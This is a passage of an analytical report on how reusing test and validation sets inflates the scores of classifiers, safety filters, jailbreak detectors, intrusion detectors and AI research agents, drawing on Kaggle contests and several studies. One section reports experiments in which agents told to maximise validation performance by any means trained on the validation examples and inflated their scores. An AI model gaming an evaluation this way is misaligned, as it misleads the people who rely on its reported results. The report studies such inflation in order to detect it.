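| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 0.72 to 1.56 points | 0 |
| MRPC | 0.99 to 1.58 points | 2 |
| RTE | 1.26 to 2.81 points | 0 |

The gap was positive for all 40 combinations of design and benchmark. It was smallest on CIFAR-10, which had by far the most data, and largest on RTE, which had the least. In nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs, tuning on test data gained nothing because the validation and test sets picked the same model.

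When every design was tuned on test data, the rankings by average score barely changed. Two adjacent designs swapped places on MRPC and two on CoLA, and in both cases their scores were too close to separate them. The top design never changed. But when only one design was tuned on test data and its rivals on validation data, 18 of the 40 overtook at least one rival.

Fregonara and colleagues also find that in 35 of 40 cases the gap is smaller than one standard deviation of the variation between runs. This comparison understates the problem, because averaging over many runs reduces random variation but not selection bias.

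The experiment also used only random search, which chooses settings without using earlier scores, so it measures selection from a fixed list and not adaptive overfitting. The researchers expect that methods that learn from earlier results could produce larger gaps.

### A correct ranking with the wrong level

These studies mostly support the rankings of models, which don't change if every score is too high by about the same amount. A developer can use the ranking alone to choose between candidates, but needs to know how high the winner's score really is to decide whether to deploy it and how many reviewers are needed to handle what it flags.

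Suppose two filters actually miss 10% and 7% of harmful prompts, and selection bias raises the reported recall of both by two percentage points. Their published miss rates are then 8% and 5%. The ranking and the three-point difference are still correct, but out of 10,000 harmful prompts, the better filter lets through 700 instead of the 500 expected from its published rate.

Fregonara and colleagues found the same thing in their experiment. On MRPC, accuracy gaps of 1.0 to 1.6 points made the error rates look 7% to 9% lower than they were, although the ranking barely changed.

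A ranking can also be wrong if competitors tune in different ways. If a company tunes its filter on a public benchmark and compares it with published filters that were not tuned on that benchmark, the comparison is one-sided, like the one that changed the rank of 18 designs. The comparison is also one-sided if one company tries many more private variants than another before publishing.

### The Jigsaw severity contest

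Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, has run several Kaggle contests on toxic comments. In one that ended in early 2022, entrants scored comments by severity. SJSU's *Kaggle Competition Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*, a university notice about the contest, lists about 14,000 comments. Annotators had marked the more toxic comment in each of a set of pairs, and a model earned a point for each pair in which it scored that comment higher.

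*Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments 14th Place Solution*, an entrant's account, reports that the test set had 200,000 pairs and that the public leaderboard used only 5% of them. When the private scores came out, most of the top 50 teams had risen by more than 1,000 places, according to *[Top 1.7%] Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments* (2022), by the entrant who came 40th out of 2,302.

The 14th-placed entrant believes that many teams overfitted to the small public leaderboard, often with simple models based on word counts. This may well be true, since the 40th-placed entrant found that such models did well on the public leaderboard and badly in cross-validation (repeated tests on held-out parts of the labelled data), while large language models did the opposite. But this entrant still added one word-count model to the final submission, and it slightly improved the private score, so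 the public leaderboard was not entirely misleading.

The changes in rank don't prove that teams overfit to the public leaderboard. If all 2,302 teams had submitted equally good models, both rankings would be random, and each team in the private top 50 would have had a 55% chance of rising at least 1,000 places, even if no team had looked at the public leaderboard.

Some teams' models were better than others, but many were probably close. The 14th-placed entrant's eight models scored between 70.8% and 71.5% in cross-validation. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error of a public score is at least 0.45 percentage points, and probably more because the same comments appear in many pairs. If hundreds of teams are within a percentage point of each other, sampling error alone can move a team by hundreds of places.

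Roelofs and colleagues left rank changes out of their analysis for this reason. Evidence of overfitting has to come from scores. If entrants overfit, the same submissions should be less accurate on the private set than on the public one, and those that adapted most to the public set should lose the most accuracy. In *Kaggle* (2018), an entrant in an earlier Jigsaw contest reported that a simple baseline model scored 0.9813 on the public set and 0.9821 on the private set, while all of the entrant's other models scored lower on the private set than on the public one. This fits mild overfitting, but it is one team's experience.

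### Deepfake contests that also changed the data

Detecting deepfakes, which are videos or images with a computer-generated face, is also a two-class problem with an adversary. In the DeepFake Detection Challenge, a Kaggle contest that Facebook organised, the public test set had 4,000 clips that actors had filmed for the project, half of them with swapped faces. The private set had 10,000 clips, of which half were similar clips of other actors and half were videos from the internet.

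*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) reports the top five models' log loss on each half of the private set. Log loss penalises confident mistakes. Lower is better, and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.69.

| Team | Clips of actors | Internet videos | Whole private set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 0.198 | 0.661 | 0.428 |
| WM | 0.179 | 0.681 | 0.428 |
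| NTechLab | 0.170 | 0.704 | 0.435 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 0.188 | 0.683 | 0.435 |
| The Medics | 0.216 | 0.662 | 0.437 |

The actor clips closely resemble the public test set, apart from new faces and a few new visual effects. The models still did well on them, so overfitting to the public clips can't have been severe. On internet videos, four of the five models did only slightly better than a constant answer of 50%, and NTechLab did worse. Most of the huge fall from the public scores to the overall private scores comes from the change in the kind of video rather than from overfitting to the leaderboard.

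NTechLab had the best score of the five on actor clips and the worst on internet videos. These teams were the top five by overall score, and their overall scores are almost equal, so a team that did better on one half must have done worse on the other. Across all submissions, however, Dolhansky and colleagues found that models that did well on one kind of video tended to do well on the other.

*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes a deepfake image detection contest designed to prevent overfitting. The organisers released the 1,000 public test images only 24 hours before the deadline and allowed one submission. They then ran the leading teams' models themselves on 1,000 private images that no entrant had seen.

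The top seven teams kept nearly the same order, but the team that was first on the public images came third on the private ones. Its public lead was 0.16 points of AUROC, far less than the standard error of about 0.9. The organisers saw no major changes in rank, so they do not suspect that anyone trained on the test images.

Scores fell by 3.8 points on average, and by 0.5 to 8.0 points for individual teams. The private images included fakes made by another method and two more kinds of image damage, so distribution shift probably caused much of the drop. Each team had a single submission, which left little opportunity for adaptive overfitting. But the stable ranking doesn't prove that there was little overfitting, since a general inflation of the public scores would also have left the order unchanged.

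### Do the reasons for small effects apply to a safety filter?

One reason that reusing a test set can cause less selection bias than expected is that the models being compared are similar. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared pairs of models from a set of 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. When models make the same mistakes, testing more of them adds fewer independent chances for one to score well by luck.

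For two equally accurate models, the correlation between errors is 1 minus the ratio of their actual disagreement rate to the rate expected if their errors were independent. Here that is 1 − 0.15/0.38, or about 0.6. Mania and colleagues also ran an automated search for CIFAR-10 model designs. Two designs with 96.8% accuracy typically agreed on 97.5% of images, which again gives a correlation of about 0.6.

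This reason probably applies to a safety filter too, but it only reduces the bias. In the running example, a correlation of 0.6 lowers the average inflation in recall for the best of 20 checkpoints from 4.0 points to 2.5.

Another reason is that the benchmark has many classes, which doesn't help a filter that has only two. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* describes an attack on ImageNet that starts with a good model and uses about 5,200 accuracy scores to improve its test result without making it any better on new images. A basic version of the attack gains 0.4 points. Concentrating on the 10,000 images the model is least confident about raises the gain to 1.4 points. If the attacker also considers only the model's two most likely classes for each image, which makes the task almost a two-class problem, the gain is 3.0 points.

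*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* recommends treating the number of hard examples as the effective size of the test set. If every reasonable checkpoint catches the same 160 of 200 harmful prompts, only the other 40 affect which checkpoint scores highest.

Serious overfitting isn't inevitable with two classes, though. AUROC is a measure for two-class problems, and most of the 40 Kaggle contests that used it showed no clear sign of serious overfitting. One of them, Santander Customer Satisfaction, received 93,584 submissions on 37,909 public examples and is not among the outliers that Roelofs and colleagues list. Many entrants may respond only to clear improvements, as the Ladder would force them to.

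Safety filters differ most from image classifiers in the size of their test sets. Mania and colleagues calculate that 50,000 images are enough to measure the accuracy of over 250,000 fixed models to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, even without allowing for similarity between the models. If a single filter has a true recall of 90%, its recall measured on 200 harmful prompts will be off by more than one percentage point over half the time.

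The contests that Roelofs and colleagues set aside as outliers also include some with small test sets. Excluding these makes sense when studying adaptive overfitting, because sampling error alone can produce large gaps in a small set. But they are the contests most like a safety evaluation with a few hundred harmful prompts. Some contests with small public sets were not listed as outliers, including one with 42,936 submissions on only 674 public examples. However, the list is based on whether submissions as a whole stray from the expected line, and the winner's score could be two points too high without changing the line much.

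A small error in accuracy can also mean a larger error in recall. In the running example, the best of 20 independent checkpoints flags about eight more harmful prompts than expected from its true recall, which is 4% of the 200 harmful prompts but only 0.7% of all 1,200. So a filter that misses 10% of harmful prompts could have a published miss rate of 6% even if its accuracy is inflated by less than one point, the typical finding on Kaggle.

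The sample size for the miss rate is the number of harmful examples, so a test set of 10,000 prompts that is 2% harmful has a sample of only 200. With 10,000 harmful prompts and a correlation of 0.8, the best-scoring of 20 checkpoints that all truly miss 10% would have an average published miss rate of 9.75%, a difference few teams would worry about. If they truly missed 1%, the published figure would average 0.92%.

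## Automated search against one validation set

In the competitions and benchmarks described so far, people mostly decided what to try next. An optimiser, or an AI agent that writes and runs its own training code, can try hundreds of candidates within days. But selection bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. If the candidates are independent and equally good, it rises from 1.9 standard errors with 20 candidates to 3.2 with 1,000.

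It probably matters more that an automated search optimises the score directly. A person who sees a suspicious jump in the score may look for a bug, but a simple optimiser keeps whichever candidate scores highest, even if the score is wrong. Many automated searches also use the same validation set to improve the candidates and to choose the final one.

### Tuning guardrails with Optuna

Abdulkadir (2025) ran such a search in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, a small master's course project on the protections around Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open language model. The model's instructions could include any combination of four passages telling it to refuse jailbreaks or malware requests. A harm classifier could also replace the model's reply with a standard refusal if the harm score reached a cutoff. The classifier was either off or set to a cutoff of 0.5 or 0.8,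 so there were 2⁴ × 3 = 48 configurations.

Abdulkadir first tested all 48 configurations on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreak prompts and 50 harmless prompts. An attack counted as successful if the classifier rated the final reply harmful. Optuna, a program for tuning settings, then searched the same configurations in 24 trials, each on 10 prompts per set. It minimised a weighted sum of malware success (40%), jailbreak success (40%), harmless prompts whose replies were rated harmful (10%) and response time (10%). Abdulkadir re-scored the top five configurations on the full sets.

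According to the paper, Optuna matched the best configurations from the full test with about a tenth of the evaluations. The quick trials used 720 prompts, a tenth of the full test's 7,200, but re-scoring used another 750, which brings the total to about a fifth.

With 50 prompts and a success rate of 45%, the standard error is 7 percentage points. The published malware success rates range from 38% to 60%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so they vary less than the sampling error of a single result. The configurations were all tested on the same prompts, so they share some of that error, and the shared part doesn't add to the spread. Even so, chance alone could produce the whole spread if their errors correlate at about 0.5.

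The classifier's better result at the higher cutoff almost certainly reflects chance. Without any safety passages, malware requests succeeded 48% of the time with the classifier off, 44% when it blocked at 0.5 (the paper's "mild" setting) and 38% when it blocked at 0.8 ("strict"). But a classifier that blocks at 0.5 blocks everything it would block at 0.8, and more, so the lower cutoff should do at least as well on the same replies. The two settings were tested on different replies, which the model generates partly at random, and the 0.8 setting probably happened to get more favorable ones.

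Averaging over configurations removes much of this noise. For the 15 combinations of safety passages with published results at both cutoffs, malware success averaged 43.7% at 0.5 and 47.5% at 0.8. It was lower at 0.5 in ten combinations, higher in three and the same in two. The paper illustrates the benefit of filtering with the fall from 48% to 38%, but the 0.8 cutoff lowered malware success by only 2.7 points on average. The benefit of the 0.5 cutoff looks more consistent, at least on these 50 prompts. Malware success fell by 6.4 points on average and did not rise in any of the 16 combinations.

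The quick trials were much noisier, with a standard error of about 16 points on 10 prompts. If Optuna had minimised malware success alone, the best of 24 equally good configurations would have looked about 22 points better than it was, assuming a correlation of 0.5. Re-scoring on 50 prompts removes most of this error, but choosing the best of five on those prompts could still make the winner look about 6 points better than it was. There was no separate test set to check the final figure.

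Abdulkadir acknowledges that the small samples give wide confidence intervals, that the prompts are all single-turn, in English, and limited to two types of harm, and that the weights in the objective were chosen by hand. The paper's most serious caveat is that the same classifier both blocks replies and judges the result, so the measurements repeat the filter's errors.

The jailbreak results suggest this caused a problem. When the classifier blocked at a cutoff of 0.5, the measured jailbreak success rate was 88% or 90% in all 16 combinations. If the judge also used that cutoff, a refusal had already replaced every reply it would have rated harmful. The remaining "successes" must then be refusals that the classifier rated harmful, perhaps because it also reads the user's prompt. In that case, Optuna was partly optimising a number that had little to do with whether the guardrail worked, and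 using more prompts would not have helped.

### Research agents on Kaggle tasks

AI research agents search a much larger space. They write training code, run it, look at a validation score and revise the code. MLE-bench tests them on past Kaggle competitions and awards a medal if the final submission would have placed high enough among the human entrants.

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) gave several agents 24 hours on each of 22 competitions. The agents scored their own solutions by cross-validation on the training data and submitted the best-scoring one. For one agent, AIDE, the medal rate implied by its validation scores kept rising, while its medal rate on the test data levelled off and then fell slightly.

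The researchers then calculated what the medal rate would have been if each final solution had been picked by its test score, which a real entrant can't see. It would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher according to the paper's introduction, or 9 to 11.6 points higher according to its detailed results. Using test scores to guide the whole search brought no further gain for two of the four agents, which had already found good solutions but failed to pick them.

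A simple remedy was to submit the three solutions with the highest validation scores and count the one that did best on the test data. This recovered about 10 points, but it lets the agent benefit from luck on the test set.

### Why an oracle gap is not selection bias

Choosing the candidate with the best test score is called oracle selection. The oracle gap is how much higher that candidate scores on the test set than the candidate with the best validation score. It is easy to confuse with selection bias, which concerns a single candidate's scores on old and new data.

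The running example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose again that 20 checkpoints all have a true recall of 90% and make independent errors:

| Harmful prompts in validation set | Harmful prompts in test set | Selection bias in validation score | Oracle gap on test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 200 | Unlimited | 4.0 points | 0 |
| Unlimited | 200 | 0 | 4.0 points |

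The oracle's choice performs no better on new prompts than any other checkpoint, so the whole oracle gap in this example is due to chance on the test set. When candidates differ in true performance, part of the gap is a real loss because the developer has missed a better candidate.

The 9 to 13 points are therefore an upper limit on what a better final choice among the same solutions could have gained. They don't measure how much the validation scores were inflated. They are also hard to interpret because they are based on medal rates, and a tiny difference in score can decide whether a solution gets a medal.

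### A fixed evaluation that the agent can't change

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new agent to close this gap. Earlier agents often designed their own validation splits and reported their own scores, so a solution could win because its split happened to be easy or its evaluation code had a bug. In some runs, a bug gave a perfect validation score and ruined the rest of the search.

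AIRA2 divides the labelled data once, before the search begins. The agent trains on 80% of it. A separate program scores each solution on another 10% to guide the search. The agent sees these search scores but never the labels in either held-out part. The final 10% is used only to choose the submission.

On 30 Kaggle competitions, the researchers measured the agent's percentile rank, roughly the share of human entrants it beat. Its average rank was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72 hours with its own evaluation, compared with 71.8 and 76.0 with the fixed evaluation. These published averages differ by 15.0 and 19.7 points, but the paper's text lists the gains from the change as 13.0 and 18.4. Choosing by test score would have added only about 4 more points.

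Hambardzumyan and colleagues got similar results whether they chose the final solution on the search set or on the untouched 10%. Test performance also improved throughout the search. They conclude that noisy evaluation, rather than memorisation of the data, caused the decline that earlier work had attributed to overfitting.

This is good evidence against severe adaptive overfitting to the search set, but it doesn't rule out selection bias, which arises because scores are noisy. An agent that tries many splits and keeps the one with the highest score will tend to keep an easy split. The comparison shows only that both sets led to about equally good choices, so the winner's score on the search set could still be too inflated to publish. The researchers expect that true overfitting might become a problem as agents get more computing power.

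### Smaller gaps do not always mean better choices

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, compared ways of organising an agent's search. On 29 MLE-bench tasks with a 24-hour limit, the oracle gap ranged from 1.9 percentile points for a single long session to 6.8 for a series of sessions that each started from scratch.

The researchers suggest that scores within a long session are comparable because the session reuses the same validation method. Independent sessions each design their own method, so the program has to rank scores that aren't on a common scale. They present this as a hypothesis, since they didn't vary the number of validation methods separately from the number of submissions.

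They also tested three remedies for independent sessions, with a 12-hour limit:

| Set-up | Percentile, chosen by validation score | Percentile, chosen by test score | Oracle gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Strict validation guidelines in the prompt | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| Fixed split with hidden labels | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |
| Shared baseline and validation method | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |

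The shared baseline more than halved the gap, but only because the best available solution got worse. The solution the agent chose was no better than before. The confidence intervals for the chosen solutions all overlap, so the experiment doesn't show that any remedy works.

Running three agents in parallel had the opposite effect, widening the gap between the best available result and the chosen one from 2.8 to 4.0 points on 14 tasks. The best available result rose from 69.3 to 71.8, but the chosen one rose only from 66.5 to 67.8. The extra candidates included better solutions, but choosing by validation score didn't reliably pick them out.

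### Comparing validation and test scores directly

In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring selection bias. They ran six agents three times on each of 18 machine learning research tasks, for 324 runs of 100 experiments each. The agents saw only validation results. At the end of each run, the benchmark software selected the version with the best validation score and tested it once.

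Zou and colleagues measured improvement over a baseline as a fraction of the metric's full range. On this scale, the agents' average test gains ranged from 0.13 to 0.19, and the average difference between validation and test gains ranged from 0.025 to 0.045. The difference was 13% to 30% of the test gain, depending on the agent.

Those differences are absolute values, so they don't show which score was higher. They also include ordinary sampling error and any distribution shift between the two sets. The average inflation is probably smaller than the average difference, though the method counts any result below the baseline as zero, which hides some disappointing results.

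Other work shows that validation gains can shrink or grow on test data. In *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), an automated system selected configurations by validation score, froze them and tested them once. On one group of datasets, a validation gain of 0.054 shrank to 0.013 on the test data. On another, the gain from changing the model grew from 0.018 to 0.023. Selection bias inflates validation gains on average, so a single gain can easily be larger on the test data.

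Differences between the validation and test sets can also affect scores much more than selection bias does. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), where AI agents repeatedly improve a system, GPT-6-Astra had the best validation score on a set of command-line tasks but scored 13.5% on the test set, behind Kimi-K3's 22.4%. Selection bias may explain only part of this reversal, because the validation and test tasks can differ in kind.

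### How much do agents learn about the validation set?

Bertran and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion. Their idea is that a good training strategy usually has a short description, such as a type of model, an optimiser and a few settings. A description that short has little room for the quirks of individual validation examples. They tested this on eight machine learning tasks:

1. An agent improves a model over as many as several hundred rounds, seeing only each version's validation score.
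2. Another agent reads the record and writes down the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words).
3. A fresh agent receives this description and the training data, but no validation data, and trains a new model.
4. The researchers compare the two models' validation scores.

If the original agent had succeeded by fitting quirks of the validation set, the new model should have done worse. In 38 of 41 cases, it came within 5% of the original score or beat it. The descriptions mattered, because an agent given a blank one did only about as well as the original agent's first attempt.

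The researchers also repeated the search with the yes-or-no feedback of their one-bit Ladder. The final models did at least as well on fresh data for all eight tasks. By the seventh improvement in 50 attempts, this feedback can reveal at most about 24 bits about the validation set. The agents therefore needed very little of the information in the exact scores.

In these runs, accuracy on validation data and accuracy on fresh data differed by at most 1.9 points across the five classification tasks. The results probably differ from those on MLE-bench in large part because Bertran and colleagues scored every model on one fixed validation set, outside the agent's workspace, much as AIRA2 does. They also cite a 2025 reanalysis of automated tuning by Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, who found that overfitting to validation scores was common and usually mild, but sometimes left developers with worse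 settings than the defaults.

The validation sets were also large, with at least 5,000 examples in every classification task. At 94% accuracy, 5,000 examples give a standard error of 0.34 points, so even the best of 300 equally good, independent models would score only about one point above its true accuracy. The simple formula therefore predicts small gaps here, whether or not the strategies have short descriptions.

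A short description offers much less protection on a small set. Naming one of 20 checkpoints takes fewer than five bits, yet in the running example the selected checkpoint's measured recall is still 4 points too high. The compression test would probably miss this, because if the original checkpoint scored 94% and a retrained one scored 90%, the relative difference would be 4.4%, within the 5% tolerance.

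The test did detect much larger errors. In a separate experiment, Bertran and colleagues let agents read the validation examples and told them to maximise validation performance by any means. Some tasks also had smaller validation sets, of as few as 200 images. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data. Descriptions of up to 128 tokens failed to reproduce the validation results at all 38 of these checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64.

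The agents inflated their scores by training on the validation examples, which is contamination rather than selection bias. A compression test could therefore expose an agent that trained on a safety team's held-out prompts, but probably not one that kept whichever of 20 checkpoints scored highest on them.

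## What has been measured on safety filters and attack detectors

Two studies have measured how much a detector's score rises when someone picks a checkpoint by its test result. The rise was at most 0.019 F1 for a jailbreak filter and 0.16 to 0.33 on another 0-to-1 scale for intrusion detectors. Other studies of guardrails report much larger gaps between scores on familiar and new prompts, but selection can explain only a small part of those gaps.

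### A jailbreak filter with nearly identical checkpoints

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* compares low-compute filters for jailbreak prompts. One of them is Mamba-130M, a small language model that the researchers trained first on hate speech, toxicity and personal data, and then on jailbreaks. They saved 18 checkpoints and kept the one with the highest average F1 over seven evaluation sets. According to the main text, they used only validation scores. But an appendix describes the original choice as test-driven, and the scores in the paper's checkpoint table match its published test results, so they almost certainly used test data to choose the checkpoint.

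They later repeated the choice with validation scores from the training logs. For each task, they compared the test F1 of the checkpoint chosen this way with the highest test F1 of any checkpoint:

| Task | Test F1, chosen on validation data | Gain from choosing on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 0.962 | 0.000 |
| Jailbreaks from five other sources | 0.985 | 0.000 |
| Obfuscated jailbreaks | 0.929 | 0.001 |
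| Hate speech | 0.799 | 0.004 |
| Personal data | 0.978 | 0.008 |
| Toxicity | 0.288 | 0.019 |

These gains are oracle gaps, so part of each may be a real difference in quality. Part of the largest gain, on toxicity, almost certainly is. The toxicity test set has about 648,000 comments, so the standard error of F1 is only about 0.001. Training on jailbreaks had also lowered the model's toxicity F1 from 0.628 to 0.287, so an earlier checkpoint really was better at that task. Selecting by validation score gave the same late checkpoint for all six tasks, probably because the validation scores measured performance on jailbreaks.

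For jailbreaks, the selection bias must have been tiny. The four published checkpoints from the end of the third epoch onwards have F1 scores between 0.960 and 0.962. On average, luck can't account for more than the top checkpoint's lead over the group average, which is about 0.001 here. Choosing on test data also didn't raise the published jailbreak score. The researchers chose by the average over seven test sets, and the checkpoint they picked has a jailbreak F1 of 0.960, while the validation scores would have led them to one with 0.962.

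### Intrusion detectors that lost about half their score

*Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) audits software that looks for attacks in a computer's activity records. These detectors represent programs, files and network connections as nodes in a graph and score how suspicious each node is. Their developers have to choose a checkpoint and a threshold, as developers of language-model guardrails do.

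The team read the released code of nine detectors and found that four used test labels to make these choices:

- Orthrus and Velox keep the checkpoint with the best test score.
- ThreaTrace retrains until its test recall exceeds 80% and its test precision exceeds 70%.
- MAGIC reads its threshold off the test results, at a recall of 99.76% on one dataset. The paper that introduced MAGIC describes a different rule, based on the false positive rate.

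Four of the others use fixed rules, training data or validation data. The ninth, Kairos, has daily cut-offs written into its code, and nobody has documented where they came from.

To measure the effect, Moon and colleagues trained 40 copies of Orthrus and 40 of Velox on data from each of two computers, CADETS and THEIA, making 160 models in total. They scored seven checkpoints of each model, then compared the checkpoint with the best test score to the last one. Keeping the last checkpoint involves no choice, so it can't introduce selection bias.

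The metric, attack detection precision (ADP), uses a list of all nodes ranked from most to least suspicious. At each point in the list, precision is the share of nodes so far that belong to an attack, and coverage is the share of attack campaigns with at least one node so far. ADP is the area under the curve of the best coverage at each precision.

| Computer | Detector | Best test score | Last checkpoint | Average fall (95% interval) |
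|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS | Orthrus | 0.526 | 0.280 | 0.245 (0.178 to 0.323) |
| CADETS | Velox | 0.334 | 0.179 | 0.155 (0.108 to 0.201) |
| THEIA | Orthrus | 0.565 | 0.274 | 0.292 (0.218 to 0.369) |
| THEIA | Velox | 0.755 | 0.423 | 0.331 (0.239 to 0.426) |

The scores fell by 44% to 52%, but Orthrus stayed ahead on CADETS and Velox on THEIA. The original ranking was therefore correct, although the original scores were too high. The ranking may be less stable in other tests. In a smaller comparison with simpler inputs, a graph-based detector led a linear one by a wide margin when the team chose checkpoints by validation loss, but the two were close when the team kept the last checkpoint.

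The effect was also smaller in most other settings. Across 30 combinations of detector and computer, the average score fell in 26, with a median fall of 0.032. Many of those detectors scored close to zero under either rule, so their scores could not fall much.

### Why the two results differ so much

The intrusion data contain very few attacks. THEIA has about 701,000 scored nodes, but 118 belong to attacks, from two campaigns. CADETS has 68 attack nodes from three campaigns. The jailbreak test set has 5,924 prompts, of which 3,168 are malicious.

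ADP makes this worse. Suppose the top node on THEIA belongs to one of the two campaigns, and thousands of harmless nodes come before the next attack node. ADP is then about 0.5, because the detector covers half of the campaigns at 100% precision. If a single harmless node moves to the top, the highest precision drops to 50% and ADP to about 0.25, so one node in 701,000 halves the score. On the jailbreak test set, by contrast, catching one more malicious prompt raises F1 by less than 0.0002.

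Checkpoints of the same intrusion detector vary far more than the late Mamba checkpoints, whose standard deviation on jailbreaks is about 0.001. If seven checkpoints of the detector were equally good on average, with roughly normal errors, a gain of 0.25 from picking the best would imply a standard deviation of about 0.18 between them.

A safety team with a few hundred harmful prompts is between these two cases. Its situation will be closer to that of the intrusion detectors if its metric depends on a handful of examples, as recall does in a rare category of harm or at a very strict false positive limit.

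### Was it luck or a better epoch?

The gain from choosing epochs on test data came mostly from picking a different epoch for each model, not from a single earlier epoch that was better for all of them. Moon and colleagues checked this by choosing each model's epoch using the average test score of the other 39 models. If too much training had harmed every model in the same way, this method would have produced most of the same gain. Instead, the resulting scores were within 0.04 of those for the last checkpoint and 0.12 to 0.33 below those for each model's own best checkpoint.

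Luck could produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that luck was the cause. One model might really be at its best after four passes through the data and another after ten, and those advantages might carry over to new attacks. The check can't rule this out because it uses the same labelled attacks throughout. The fall in the table is therefore the sum of selection bias and any real improvement from choosing checkpoints. Separating the two would require scoring the chosen checkpoints on new attack campaigns against the same computers.

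In the audit, the scoring method inflates results more than selection does. ThreaTrace reports 93.8% precision on CADETS, but only 7 of the 994 nodes it flagged are on its own list of attack nodes. Its scoring method counts a missed attack node as detected if it is within two links of a detected one, and ignores false alarms within two links of an attack node.

### Malicious prompts from an unseen dataset

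Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 public datasets of about 105,000 malicious and harmless prompts and trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The AUROC was 0.997 on the official test splits that six of the datasets provide. When Fomin instead left out one dataset at a time, trained a probe on the rest and tested it on the missing one, the AUROC over all the datasets together was 0.912. With three other language models, scores on this leave-one-out test were 8 to 16.5 points lower than in ordinary cross-validation.

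Selection can hardly explain this gap, because the test splits have almost 49,000 prompts and Fomin used a simple classifier with fixed settings. For the other language models, Fomin chose the layer to probe by its accuracy on the left-out datasets. That would make the lower figure slightly too high and understate the gap.

The probes seem to have learned to recognise the datasets. Six datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so for those the source determines the label. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's source from the same activations with 89% accuracy. Recognising the source doesn't help with prompts from a new one. When a dataset of attempts to extract a password was left out of training, the miss rate on it rose from 0.5% to 20.6%. When the Enron emails, which are all harmless, were left out, the false positive rate on them rose from 0.8% to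 17.4%. The tests with and without each dataset in training use somewhat different samples from it, but this is unlikely to explain such large differences.

Single-class datasets aren't the whole explanation, since accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on average across five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

The pooled AUROC may exaggerate the loss of ranking ability. A different probe scores each left-out dataset, so the calculation compares harmful prompts scored by one probe with harmless prompts scored by another, and the probes' scales may differ. But shifting scales would also hurt a developer who uses a fixed threshold, so this part of the drop in AUROC still matters.

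Duplicates, by contrast, make the test slightly too easy. Fomin found that 10.5% of the data were exact copies shared between datasets, all of them harmless prompts. When one dataset is held out for testing, copies of some of its prompts remain in the training data.

The score falls further when the new data are less familiar. When Fomin left out whole categories of attack instead of single datasets, the AUROC fell by another 2.8 points. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* reports a far larger drop for LightGBM, a classifier that relies on word and character frequencies. Its recall was 95.9% on familiar sources, but only 26.0% when the researchers trained it on four sources and tested it on five others.

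### Public prompts and new ones

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy was only 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests that the guardrails may have been trained on the public benchmarks or overfitted to their style.

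Accuracy is a poor basis for this comparison because the two sets have different shares of harmless prompts. Going by the paper's counts for each category, about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that allows almost everything will therefore look much better on the public set. Recall can be estimated from the published totals by assuming that each guardrail treated the ten new harmless prompts as it treated harmless prompts in general:

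| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

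The mix of prompts explains nearly all of the 26-point gap for LlamaGuard-3-8B, since the model missed about four in five harmful prompts in both sets. The mix explains none of the drop in accuracy for Qwen3Guard, because its recall fell even more, by about 61 points.

Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught only about half of the harmful prompts in each set and misclassified about a third of the harmless ones. Young concludes that it generalises best because the gap between its scores on the two sets is the smallest. But random guessing would produce no gap, so a small gap means little without a good score on new data.

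Picking the best of many versions could not have produced Qwen3Guard's gap. With 800 harmful public prompts and a recall of 91%, the standard error is about one point, so the best of a million equally good, independent candidates would gain only about five points. Adaptive overfitting can in theory inflate a score more, but a gap this large would require an enormous amount of feedback, and nothing in the study suggests that Alibaba tuned the model that way.

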